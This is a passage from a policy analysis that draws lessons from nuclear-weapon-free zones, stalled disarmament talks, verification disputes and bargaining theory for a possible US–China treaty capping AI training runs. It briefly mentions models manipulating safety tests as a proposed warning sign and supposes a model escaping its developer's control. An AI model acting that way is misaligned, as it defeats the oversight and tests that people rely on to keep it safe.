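| Semipalatinsk (Central Asia) | 1997, first joint declaration | September 2006 | 5 ratifications (all the states) | March 2009 | 9.5, then 2.5 | Britain, China, France, Russia |

The dates of first proposal are the least certain figures here. Southeast Asian governments declared in 1971 that they wanted a neutral region, more than a decade before they discussed a specific nuclear treaty, and Samuel and colleagues report that Central Asian states still dispute who had the idea first. On any reasonable choice of dates, though, each zone took longer to get from first proposal to signature than from signature to entry into force.

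Africa waited longest, both for a treaty and for its entry into force. Its leaders called for a nuclear-free continent in 1964, while France was testing bombs in the Algerian Sahara. South Africa then secretly built nuclear weapons, and a treaty for the whole continent made little sense until South Africa had dismantled them. The treaty opened for signature in 1996, after the end of apartheid, and took another thirteen years to gain the 28 ratifications it needed to enter into force. Its implementing body, the African Commission on Nuclear Energy, had no secretariat until 2015. Samuel and colleagues found that the commission still has too few staff and that many governments hardly know what it does. By their count, ten of the treaty's 53 signatories have yet to ratify.

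States in the South Pacific and Southeast Asia already met regularly through the Pacific Islands Forum and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The treaties creating nuclear-weapon-free zones in these regions both took effect within about sixteen months of opening for signature, and the two organisations still administer them. Central Asia had no such organisation. Each state there had a veto because all of them had to ratify, but there were only five, and by 1997 they regarded the zone as a joint project. Their treaty still has no secretariat. It relies on yearly meetings and unusually strict inspection rules, which require every party to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol and so give inspectors wider access than ordinary safeguards do.

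The five cases suggest that the number of governments that must ratify a treaty matters at least as much as the share, though they are too few to isolate the effect of a threshold. The African treaty needed ratification by only about half of the region's states and took thirteen years to enter into force, while the Central Asian treaty needed ratification by all of them and took two and a half.

### Separate protocols for the nuclear powers

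A zone treaty cannot by itself restrain the countries whose weapons the region has most reason to fear, because they lie outside the region and would have to disarm to join. Drafters therefore attach protocols, which are separate agreements that outside states can sign and ratify. The later treaties take effect whether or not any outside state accepts the protocols.

Most of the protocols contain one or more of three promises. The best known is a negative security assurance, a legally binding promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's parties. The five states that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can give this assurance. The second, in the South Pacific and African protocols, is a promise not to test nuclear devices in the zone. The third is a promise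 by outside countries with territories in the region to apply the zone's rules there.

Tlatelolco is the only zone for which all five nuclear powers have ratified every protocol open to them, and even there, ratifying Protocol II took them ten years. Britain ratified it in 1969, the United States in 1971, France and China in 1974, and the Soviet Union in 1979. Most of the Latin American parties had waived the conditions for entry into force before the first nuclear power ratified, so they were asking the nuclear powers to respect a treaty that was already in force among them.

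**Southeast Asia.** No nuclear power has signed the Bangkok protocol. The main obstacle is the size of the zone, which includes the parties' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore in which a coastal state controls fishing and minerals. ASEAN governments chose this scope partly because of the strategic importance of the South China Sea. The nuclear powers worry that it could restrict the movement of their ships and submarines. They have offered to sign with reservations, but ASEAN has refused to accept the reservations.

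Some of the officials whom Samuel and colleagues consulted also gave a procedural reason, which was that ASEAN did not consult the nuclear powers closely enough before it settled the text in 1995. Serious talks began only in 2012, and each year a new ASEAN chair with many other duties takes responsibility for them. China has reportedly promised to sign without reservations, but nobody the researchers consulted thought it was close to signing.

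**The South Pacific.** France was still testing nuclear weapons in Polynesia when the Treaty of Rarotonga opened for signature. It signed the protocols, which included a ban on testing, in March 1996, on the same day as Britain and the United States. France had carried out its last test two months earlier, so accepting the ban no longer required it to give anything up.

The United States has signed the protocols for the South Pacific, African and Central Asian zones but has ratified none of them. President Obama sent the South Pacific and African protocols to the Senate in 2011 and the Central Asian protocol in 2015, but the Senate has not approved them. Samuel and colleagues note that the United States has not ratified even where doing so would have few strategic drawbacks. They also found that Pacific governments are wary of pushing for ratification, because a dispute with the United States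 could harm them more than the lack of ratification does.

Diego Garcia complicates the African zone because the island hosts an American military base and lies in the Chagos Archipelago, whose status has long been in dispute. Spain, which has territories near the African coast, has not signed the protocol meant for it.

Several nuclear powers qualified their South Pacific ratifications with statements that preserve their freedom to act in self-defence, move weapons through the area or respond if a party breaks the treaty. OPANAL, the agency for the Latin American and Caribbean zone, is still discussing similar statements with the nuclear powers decades after they ratified.

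Samuel and colleagues argue that a zone can achieve much of its purpose without the protocols, because its most immediate benefit is that neighbours no longer have to fear each other's nuclear programmes. They rely largely on interviews with officials who run the zones, and the British government funded the project, so their account is likely to be sympathetic. The argument still seems right for Latin America, where Argentina and Brazil were plausible rivals. It is weaker for Southeast Asia, where the main nuclear danger has always come from outside the region.

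Mongolia, which lies between Russia and China and belongs to no zone, tried to get similar promises on its own. It declared itself free of nuclear weapons in 1992 and banned their stationing and transit by law in 2000. The five powers responded with a joint statement that year and parallel declarations in 2012. These were political commitments. The powers did not want other single states to ask for the same, so they insisted that Mongolia's case was unique.

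### The Middle East

Iran and Egypt proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East in 1974, when most of the zones in the table were no more than ideas. In 1995 the parties to the NPT adopted a resolution calling for a zone there free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution in favour of the nuclear-weapon-free zone by 173 votes to 3, with 3 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

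The proposed Middle East zone has a clear negotiating mandate. In 2018 the General Assembly decided to convene a conference every year until it had drawn up a legally binding treaty, with the states of the region deciding by consensus. The autonomous weapons talks have no comparable commitment to produce a treaty. At the close of the conference's sixth session, in November 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres was encouraged by "tangible and steady progress", according to the United Nations' *Encouraged by 'Tangible and Steady Progress', Secretary-General Assures Conference* (2025).

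Israel does not attend. It is widely believed to be the only state in the region with nuclear weapons, although it neither confirms nor denies having them. In October 2026 its representative told the General Assembly's First Committee that Israel did not recognise "this unrealistic process", PressAfrik reported in *Désarmement nucléaire* (2026). The seventh session went ahead in New York from 16 to 20 November. Oman's ambassador, who presided, urged the absent states to take part, according to Al-Manar (2026), a broadcaster run by Hezbollah.

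Russia's delegate, Mikhail Ulyanov, called Israel's refusal the main obstacle. The United States also stays away, but he thought its absence made no practical difference to the discussions, according to Javan Online (2026), an Iranian news site. In his speech, Iran's envoy blamed the lack of a zone on Israel's refusal to join the NPT and condemned American and Israeli attacks on his country in June 2025 and February 2026, including strikes on nuclear sites, ABNA24 reported in *Iran's UN envoy criticizes Western double standards over nuclear non-proliferation* (2026). Both accounts come from governments hostile to Israel's position. Israel has long replied that regional peace and recognition have to come before disarmament.

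The delegates in New York could perhaps agree on a text without Israel, but it is less clear what that text would achieve. In Latin America, a zone of eleven states was already useful to its members, because none of their neighbours had a bomb and each new party made it less likely that one would get one. In the Middle East, the other states have already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. If they used a Tlatelolco-style waiver to bring a zone into force among themselves, they would mostly repeat those promises and would give up the little leverage that a joint treaty offers them over Israel. A waiver works when the early parties gain something from each other, but here only Israel can provide the main thing the others want.

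### The UN's guidelines and its new study

In 1999 the UN Disarmament Commission, a body in which all UN members discuss disarmament, agreed on guidelines for future zones. Under these guidelines, states within the region should propose the zone and agree to it freely, and all of them should take part in the negotiations. They should consult the nuclear powers while drafting the treaty and its protocols, to make it easier for those powers to sign and ratify. The zone needs clear borders and effective verification, and it must respect existing international law, including freedom of navigation at sea.

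The guidelines are non-binding recommendations. Their advice on consultation and on the sea addresses the two complaints about the Bangkok treaty, which was then four years old and whose protocol no state had signed. They also recommend full participation, which the Middle East lacks, but they don't say what to do when a state declines to take part.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked for a group of up to 25 experts to prepare a new study of existing and potential nuclear-weapon-free zones (Reaching Critical Will, *Meeting of experts to prepare a comprehensive study*). The UN's only previous comprehensive study dates from the 1970s, when Tlatelolco was the only zone, as the UN's disarmament chief pointed out in May 2026 (Nakamitsu (2026), in *Opening Remarks at Side Event*). The 2024 resolution also lets governments without an expert in the group attend its meetings and address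 it (UN General Assembly, *Comprehensive study of the question of nuclear-weapon-free zones in all its aspects* (2024)). The Secretary-General collected the views of states and regional organisations in a June 2025 report (United Nations, *Comprehensive study of the question of nuclear-weapon-free zones in all its aspects* (2025)).

The experts met in December 2025, were still at work in May 2026, and do not appear to have published their findings by December 2026. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN and Partners High-Level Dialogue on Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zones for Nuclear Risk Reduction* reports that they are looking at lessons from the existing zones and at possible new ones, including in the Middle East. The same organisation published the study by Samuel and colleagues to support the experts' work. The study's main practical advice is that a zone needs a recognisable contact point, regular meetings,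 a way to keep its records and experience when staff change, the capacity to deal with outside powers, and a link between the treaty's promises and inspections.

### How far the analogy with AI holds

Nuclear-weapon-free zones can reasonably be compared to a treaty on advanced AI. States that join a zone renounce a weapon that most of them don't have, and every country could still promise not to build superintelligence because nobody has built it yet. Hamel-Green, an Australian scholar of the zones, credits them with significant roles in preventing or reversing the spread of nuclear weapons. The zones also show that states with few military resources can write rules that great powers later accept.

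There is better evidence that nuclear-weapon-free zones prevent states from acquiring nuclear weapons than that they make states give them up. No zone has yet led a state to give up nuclear weapons it wanted to keep. South Africa had dismantled its bombs, and Kazakhstan had given up the Soviet warheads on its soil, before either signed a zone treaty.

The United States and China also differ from the typical zone member. Their nearest counterparts are Argentina and Brazil, which had no nuclear weapons but each had an advanced nuclear programme and a rival next door. Those two were among the last to accept the obligations of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, about 27 years after it opened for signature, and they did so only after they had started inspecting each other. If the parallel holds, the United States and China would need a working arrangement with each other before a wide treaty could bind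 them. That arrangement would also be harder to reach, because they lead the world in AI and their companies sell it worldwide, whereas Argentina and Brazil had no comparable position in nuclear technology.

Geography also weakens the comparison. A country benefits from knowing that no nuclear missiles are stationed across its border. Suppose that the Latin American states banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP on their territory. They could enforce the ban because data centres have fixed locations, and it would stop companies from moving forbidden runs there to escape a cap elsewhere. But a model trained in California or Hangzhou would still reach Latin American users over the internet, and if it caused a catastrophe, the zone's borders would give no protection. A regional AI ban could therefore support a global cap, but it could not provide much safety on its own.

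A protocol for the two AI powers would not solve this problem. Nuclear protocols require relatively little, mainly a promise not to attack countries that have no nuclear weapons, yet the United States has ratified those of only one zone out of five. A protocol to an AI treaty would have to require the United States and China to stop training larger models. This is the treaty's central and hardest obligation, and protocols are the part of the zone system with the poorest record of ratification.

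The zones could also rely on an existing inspectorate, the IAEA. It was ten years old when the Treaty of Tlatelolco opened for signature, and Article 13 required each party to start negotiating a safeguards agreement with it within 180 days of ratifying. No agency currently inspects data centres, so an AI treaty would have to create one or persuade an existing body to do it.

Some of the drafting techniques still carry over, and the waiver is the most useful. In the earlier example, the Training Limits Treaty could not bind the states that had ratified it until China ratified too. With a clause like Article 28, Canada or Japan could waive that condition for itself and start registering its chips and applying the cap at once. The United States could ratify but keep the condition, so the cap would not bind it until China ratified. The early parties would gain some experience of inspections,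 and companies would have fewer places where they could avoid the cap. None of this would slow the two leading countries, and it might even reduce the pressure on them if enough governments treated the partial treaty as a success.

Brazil ratified its nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty 26 years before the treaty bound it. This suggests that if an AI treaty allows a similar gap, its depositary should publish separate lists of the states that have ratified it and the states it binds, so that no government can claim to be bound when it has only ratified.

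An AI treaty could also adapt Tlatelolco's two-part zone. Each party could take on duties that make sense for a country acting alone, such as registering chips or reporting serious incidents, as soon as it waived the conditions for entry into force. The cap, and other duties that would put a country at a disadvantage if its rival stayed out, could wait until all the required countries had ratified.

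Under the inspection amendments of 1992, the treaty took effect for Argentina, Brazil and Chile with rules that limited who could see sensitive information. These rules are relevant to AI because companies guard their model weights and training methods at least as closely as enrichment plants guard their designs. AI negotiators would do better to write such rules into the first text than to add them 25 years later.

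The Bangkok protocol's history is a reason to bring the United States and China into the drafting of an AI treaty early, even if other countries start the process. However, a powerful state that helps to write a treaty will try to narrow it. The Central Asian states accepted a restrictive definition of their zone and got four ratifications of their protocol, while ASEAN insisted on including its surrounding seas and has none. An AI treaty might face a similar choice over whether to cover military models or research into better training methods. Leaving them out would make the treaty easier to sign, but the most dangerous work may continue in those areas.

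## What makes negotiations stall or advance?

In the summer of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to agree on a ban on most nuclear tests. The Conference on Disarmament, a permanent negotiating body in Geneva that now has 65 member states, agreed in 1995 to negotiate a treaty on the raw materials of nuclear weapons and has barely begun. Writers on arms control usually explain such differences in pace by decision rules, the choice of forum, disputes over verification, the gains that governments expect from delay, or shocks that change leaders' views. The cause matters because a new forum can get around a procedural block but doesn't help when a government is delaying because it expects better terms later.

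### The consensus rule and the fissile-material talks

The treaty proposed in Geneva would end the production of fissile material (highly enriched uranium and plutonium) for weapons. The UN General Assembly called for it unanimously in 1993. The next year the Conference asked Canada's ambassador, Gerald Shannon, to find out what its members wanted the treaty to cover. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that even the usual name, "cut-off treaty", was awkward because it refers only to future production. Shannon's mandate of March 1995 avoided the problem by letting delegations raise existing stocks once negotiations began.

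The negotiations barely began. The Conference needs consensus on its programme of work each year as well as on any treaty. Disputes over landmines and nuclear disarmament held up the negotiating committee, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and China and Russia wanted parallel talks on weapons in outer space. The members set up the committee in August 1998, near the end of that year's session. According to NTI, they could not agree on a programme of work in 1999, so the committee did not meet again.

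American policy also changed twice. In 2004 the United States surprised other delegates by announcing that it no longer thought a ban could be verified, and its 2006 draft left out the requirement for effective verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT)*. President Obama went back to supporting a verifiable treaty in 2009.

Pakistan has been the main obstacle since then. It fears that a ban on future production would lock in its disadvantage against India, which has a larger stockpile, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) at a Glance* (2024). In a statement to the General Assembly's First Committee, Pakistan (2025) called a treaty that left existing stocks alone a "non-starter" and complained that its main advocates would give up nothing. The complaint has some basis, since the United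 States, Britain, France and Russia have all declared that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons, and most observers believe China has stopped too. Pakistan and India still produce it. In 2015 the world had about 1,340 tons of highly enriched uranium, enough for 76,000 simple bombs, and countries with nuclear weapons owned nearly all of it.

An AI treaty could run into the same objection. If it capped new training runs but left existing models and chips alone, a country in second place would see it much as Pakistan sees the cut-off.

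The consensus rule explains why the Conference on Disarmament has no agreed text, since any one of its 65 members can block one. Members recognised a "longstanding impasse" in a 2022 decision, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces. They still held 29 formal plenary meetings in 2025, and their group on nuclear disarmament "extensively discussed areas of possible convergence related to the possible future work", according to the report by the Conference on Disarmament (2025). The same rule let a few states at UN talks block a mandate on autonomous weapons in November 2026, although around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

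But the Conference also completed the Chemical Weapons Convention by consensus in 1992. Pakistan's ambassador, presiding over the Conference in August 2026, compared it to a bus that is not at fault if its passengers cannot agree on a destination (Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026)). Pakistan has an obvious interest in this view, but the view is at least partly right. Majority voting would produce a text, but Pakistan could refuse to sign it and continue making plutonium. The consensus rule explains why there is no text, but removing it would not settle the dispute over stocks, which is why there is no agreement.

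### Leaving the forum

Supporters of a ban on landmines avoided the consensus rule by negotiating outside the CCW, the weapons convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. In May 1996 the parties to the CCW tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada hosted a conference of governments that favoured a ban. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to sign a treaty banning landmines before the end of 1997.

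Austria supplied a draft for this Ottawa process. A conference in Oslo adopted the final text in September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it that December. At Oslo, the United States asked for an exception covering the Korean peninsula. It could have held up the treaty in the CCW until it got one, but the other states at Oslo refused, and the United States stayed out.

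Norway and its partners repeated the method in 2007 for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) identify four ways this Oslo process differed from the CCW. States committed to the goal before they negotiated, they had a two-year deadline, they could vote, and campaign groups took part alongside governments. Wan and colleagues count 111 states that signed the resulting convention, and they recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons.

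Negotiations on the 1963 test ban also left their multilateral forum, but moved to a smaller one. An 18-nation committee in Geneva had been discussing a ban, and the three nuclear powers with the most at stake finished the treaty by themselves in Moscow, then invited all other states to join. Changing the forum can therefore either exclude the states that object or bring together only the states whose consent is essential, and the two methods suit different treaties.

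The Ottawa method suits a treaty that is useful even if the objectors stay out. A country that clears its minefields and destroys its stocks makes its own farmers safer, whether or not the United States does the same. The treaty's supporters also hoped to make landmines disreputable everywhere. Wan and colleagues argue that the cluster-munitions convention has damaged the reputations of those who use the weapons, though they acknowledge that Russia and Ukraine have used them openly. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

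Even a landmine treaty is limited in what it can do without the main powers. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Ottawa treaty. All five border Russia, which never joined. The ban had seemed acceptable to them while they thought an attack unlikely, but after Russia invaded Ukraine they decided they might need mines to defend themselves.

The absence of the main powers would matter much more for a treaty on AI development. If 111 states adopted the Training Limits Treaty without the United States and China, most would be promising not to do something none of their companies could do anyway. As with a regional ban, they would also still be exposed to models trained outside. Unlike the landmine ban, where a party gets much of the benefit from its own compliance, a training cap would benefit a party mainly through the compliance of the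 countries leading in AI.

A coalition without the United States and China could still gain practice in inspections, like the early parties to a treaty with a waiver. It would have more influence if it included the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, because members could then make supplies conditional on respecting the cap. Few governments would lightly put such economic pressure on the two most powerful countries in the world. The small meeting in Moscow is probably a better model than Ottawa for the central limit on training.

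### Verification disputes

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no system for checking compliance. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union joined the convention but ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. In 1995 the parties started negotiating a protocol to add compliance checks, in a body called the Ad Hoc Group.

By 2001 the Group's chairman had produced a compromise text. Under it, states would declare relevant facilities, and inspectors would check the declarations by visiting some of those facilities at random. According to NTI, inspectors could also investigate if one country accused another of developing or using biological weapons.

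On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the protocol. He told the Group that it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). He also said that the traditional approach to arms control was "not a workable structure for biological weapons" (quoted in Dando and Whitby (2025)). This argument was technically serious because a factory that makes vaccines has much of the equipment needed to make a weapon, and a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock after the inspectors leave.

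Verification may not have been the whole reason. Before the collapse, an Arms Control Association article argued that the text was generous to the United States on every point Washington considered critical. Mahley refused to support the text "even with changes", the Acronym Institute reported. He also rejected further work on any such protocol, and *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) called this a double rejection. That December the United States was the only country that wanted to end the Group's mandate, according to the Arms Control Association. A government that objected only to particular inspections would normally have proposed different ones. The Bush administration may sincerely have thought that no version could work, but it was sceptical of arms treaties in general, and in the same month it announced that it would withdraw from the treaty limiting missile defences.

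Negotiators can get past a verification dispute by narrowing the treaty, as they did with the Partial Test Ban of 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union had bargained for six years over a ban on all nuclear tests. According to *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998), they were stuck on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its territory and how inspectors would carry them out. Soviet leaders expected the inspectors to spy, and Nikita Khrushchev did not believe the American envoy Averell Harriman when he denied it.

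The negotiators in Moscow banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory, but left out underground tests. If one side resumed the banned tests, the other could do the same. The treaty entered into force that October and greatly reduced radioactive fallout. It did not stop the arms race, and both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before, nearly all underground.

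An AI treaty could use the same technique and limit only very large training runs, which need big data centres and a lot of electricity. It would probably have a similar drawback, because developers could turn to better algorithms and data instead, just as weapons testing moved underground.

How often do governments settle for weak oversight? Wan and colleagues looked at 128 arms agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database at Uppsala University, and sorted them into four groups:

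- agreements under which an independent body can check compliance
- agreements under which states report on themselves and nobody checks
- agreements that provide only for consultation
- agreements with no oversight at all

The last group was the largest, with nearly 40% of the agreements. They also found that governments concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Two followed in the 2010s, including New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

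The analysis came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, at which about 60 professionals, young researchers and graduate students worked with the data. That was enough time to sort treaties into broad categories and find a pattern worth investigating, but not to settle the difficult cases. Wan and colleagues count SALT, the American and Soviet arms agreements of the 1970s, among the achievements of independent inspection, but under SALT each superpower watched the other with its own satellites. The figure of zero for the 2000s is also doubtful, because the Central Asian zone treaty, which opened for signature in 2006, requires its members to accept IAEA inspections.

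Such a count gives a minor border agreement the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also doesn't show whether a treaty without oversight needed any. The Partial Test Ban, for example, set up no inspectorate, but cheating would have been hard to hide. The reason for the decline after the 1990s isn't clear from the count either. Wan and colleagues attribute it to the loss of a rare combination of mutual trust and mutual vulnerability. That is plausible, but governments may also have had fewer obvious subjects left to negotiate after dealing with chemical weapons, nuclear tests and the largest Cold War arsenals. The decline is probably real, and it is a bad sign for an AI treaty that depends on inspectors.

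### Why a lasting agreement is harder to reach

Governments sometimes cite verification problems when they oppose a deal for other reasons. In the 1950s, American officials said that arms limits were unenforceable without inspections inside the Soviet Union. But in a June 1955 memo, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles gave another reason for not settling. He wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, so the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. He expected the cost of the arms race to force the Soviet Union to back down first.

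The political scientist Fearon modeled this kind of reasoning. Earlier theorists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, which they called the "shadow of the future", because each can punish cheating later. Fearon agrees that this makes an agreement easier to enforce. But states first have to choose among several possible agreements, and the longer the chosen one will last, the more it is worth holding out for better terms.

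In the model, two states can choose between two deals. Both would rather have either deal than none, but state 1 prefers the first and state 2 the second. The first deal is worth *x* a year to state 1 and 1 − *x* to state 2. The second is worth *y* to state 1 and 1 − *y* to state 2, where *x* is greater than *y*. Each state waits for the other to give in, and for every year without a deal, state 1 loses *c*₁ and state 2 loses *c*₂. Both discount the future at a rate *r*, so a low *r* means they are patient.

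Once they have a deal, either state can cheat. It then earns a larger amount, *a*, until the other notices after a delay Δ, and cooperation ends for good. A state that receives *s* a year under the deal, and would lose *c* a year without it, has no reason to cheat as long as

*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *s*)]

A patient state can therefore be trusted to comply even if detection is slow. The bargaining works the other way. If neither state gives in at once, the average wait for an agreement is

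(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

Since *r* is in the denominator, the wait gets longer as the states become more patient. They lose less by postponing the benefits, and they will gain from the better deal for longer.

An example with invented numbers illustrates both effects. The two deals split the benefits 75–25 and 25–75, so *x* is 0.75 and *y* is 0.25. Each side loses 1 for every year without a deal, and a side that cheats successfully gains 20 a year.

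| Discount rate | Longest detection delay at which both deals hold | Average wait for a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | About six weeks | About five months |
| 10% a year | About seven months | Two years |

The patient states can live with much slower inspections, but they take five times as long to agree.

Patient states can still settle within a year. In one of Fearon's examples, with a discount rate of 10%, they do so about 63% of the time, even in the slowest version of the bargaining. He also examines a version in which each state knows how much delay harms it but not how much delay harms the other. Holding out is then evidence of strength, because a state that suffers less from having no deal can wait longer. More patient states take longer to settle in this version too.

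Fearon admits that theory gives no clear answer about delay when negotiators can propose a compromise between two deals, as real negotiators usually can. He also names other causes of slow talks, such as technical complexity and the time needed to build support at home. His evidence is suggestive. Border disputes, where a settlement is meant to be permanent, often last for decades, while central banks quickly agree on short joint interventions in currency markets. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made their key concessions in 1967 only when the American president's authority to negotiate was about to run out. But the Uruguay Round, his next example, ran past three such deadlines.

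The prediction of long delays applies to lasting treaties that divide burdens or advantages unequally, as a limit on AI would. Treaties creating nuclear-weapon-free zones are also meant to last indefinitely, but all the members of a zone give up the same weapons on much the same terms. In the model, the difference between *x* and *y* is then small, so states have little to gain by holding out. This would explain how Latin American states agreed on their treaty in four years.

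Fearon warns that past negotiations make bargaining over terms seem more important, compared with verification, than it really is. Governments that think cheating would go unnoticed have no reason to bargain seriously and may never start, so the talks that historians can study are mostly those in which verification looked manageable.

In talks among many states, a state that holds out also risks the others going ahead without it. France and Germany threatened Britain with this in the 1980s, during negotiations over the European Community's single market. In the Ottawa and Oslo processes, states did go ahead without the holdouts. The threat only works on a state whose participation isn't essential, and an AI treaty needs both the United States and China.

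### Two AI powers with changing positions

The balance of bargaining power stays fixed in Fearon's model, but in AI both governments expect it to shift, though perhaps in different directions. Suppose a treaty would produce benefits worth 100 units a year, and its terms decide how the United States and China share them. The United States is ahead and can insist on a 60–40 split in its favor. Both governments expect China to catch up in two years, after which the split would be 50–50. For simplicity, there is no discounting, and neither side gets anything before they sign.

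If the treaty will be useful for only five years from now, China should sign at once. It would get 40 units a year for five years, or 200 in total. If it waited two years, it would get 50 units a year for the remaining three, or 150. If the treaty will be useful for twenty years, China does better by waiting, with 900 units against 800. The break-even point is ten years. If the added danger of each year without a treaty also reduces China's total by 20 units, the break-even point rises to fourteen years, so a government that takes the risk of catastrophe seriously has less reason to wait.

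Negotiators could write the expected change into the treaty, with a 60–40 split in favor of the United States for two years and an equal split afterwards. China would then gain nothing by waiting, and the United States would keep its larger share for two more years. In practice, the treaty might cap AI development at the level of current American models, which Chinese companies would still be allowed to reach.

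But China might keep gaining and ask for still more later. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) studies bargaining between two sides whose relative strength changes over time. The side that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use that strength later. This gives the other side a reason to choose a wasteful conflict now, and the reason gets stronger the more that side cares about the future. Tingley's experiment supported this prediction. Governments may not behave like participants in an experiment, but the logic fits the worry in Washington. If American leaders expect China to overtake them and then rewrite the treaty, they may prefer to use their lead while they have it.

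A deal is hardest to reach when both sides expect their bargaining position to improve. American officials may expect AI systems that do AI research to widen their lead, while Chinese officials expect to close a gap of only a few months. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100 units a year, and each thinks it could demand 60 a year after waiting two years with nothing. To sign a twenty-year deal today, each would want at least 54 a year, and together that exceeds the 100 available. For a five-year deal, each would accept 36, which leaves 28 units a year to bargain over.

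A treaty with a short term would be easier to conclude, although each side would spend the last years preparing for it to expire. A shared estimate of where the two governments stood would also help, since part of the problem is that their forecasts conflict. A joint assessment of capabilities could narrow the difference, but each side would have to reveal what it now hides.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) suggests that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs that would require certain kinds of development to slow or stop, instead of negotiating the speed of development. The signs could include a rapid increase in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate safety tests. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable, with consequences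 serious enough that it isn't worthwhile.

The proposal has an advantage, because two governments may find it easier to agree on what a disaster looks like than on how fast to develop AI. They would still argue over who has to slow down when the warning signs appear. The leading country would probably reach those signs first. If only that country had to slow down, the other could catch up, but if both had to, the leader would keep its lead. The negotiators would have to choose between these rules, and each government can already guess which one would suit it.

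### Shocks

The quickest treaty among these cases followed the explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Experts met at the IAEA in Vienna that summer and drafted a Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The agency's members adopted it on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion.

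Chernobyl gave every government, even those that distrusted each other, a reason to want early warning. It also helped speed up the early notification convention that the IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before, which experts could build on. Only three states had to consent for the convention to enter into force, and a state could consent by signature alone. The convention was also easier to agree on because it required very little. A party has to tell countries that may be affected when and where an accident happened and what they need to know to protect themselves, but it does not have to make its reactors safer or admit inspectors. By contrast, a treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants took until 1994.

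Shocks can also strengthen an existing weak agreement. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risks, argues in Asterisk that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was at first "more signal than barrier". After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries agreed on lists of equipment that they would sell only under safeguards. After the Gulf War of 1991 revealed Iraq's secret weapons programme, the IAEA developed stricter inspections. Robichaud concludes that people worried about AI should not despair if the first rules are weak. His conclusion assumes that a survivable shock will come before any catastrophe.

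Other shocks have led nowhere or made agreement harder. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan of 1946. In May 2026 the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document, for the third time in a row. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the war in Iran and the nuclear powers' refusal to talk seriously about disarmament. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) names Iran and the United States among the few states whose disputes the delegates could not overcome. Unlike Chernobyl, which frightened governments about a common danger, the war in Iran gave them more reason to fear each other.

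An AI disaster could advance negotiations or stall them. If a model escaped its developer's control and damaged several countries, governments might cooperate, as they did after Chernobyl in 1986. If the disaster looked like an attack, or if one country blamed another's negligence, they might speed up their own AI programmes instead. The hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small shock of the first kind, and calls for restraint at the UN followed within about two months. A duty to report accidents would be the easiest part of an AI treaty to adopt quickly, especially if it has already been drafted. A cap on training would demand far more of governments, and the fear that follows an accident may fade before they agree on the cap's terms.

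## Why are signed treaties left unratified?

A government can usually sign a treaty on its own authority, but ratification often depends on legislators, ministries or interest groups who took no part in the talks and may want something different. The United States helped write both the nuclear test ban, which it signed in 1996, and the Arms Trade Treaty, which it signed in 2013, but it has ratified neither.

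### Two negotiations at once

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international bargaining as a "two-level game". Negotiators bargain with each other at the first level and must each win domestic approval at the second. A country's "win-set" is Putnam's term for all the agreements that would pass at home. Two countries can make a treaty only if their win-sets overlap. The people voting at home can only accept or reject the text, because any change reopens the talks with the other side.

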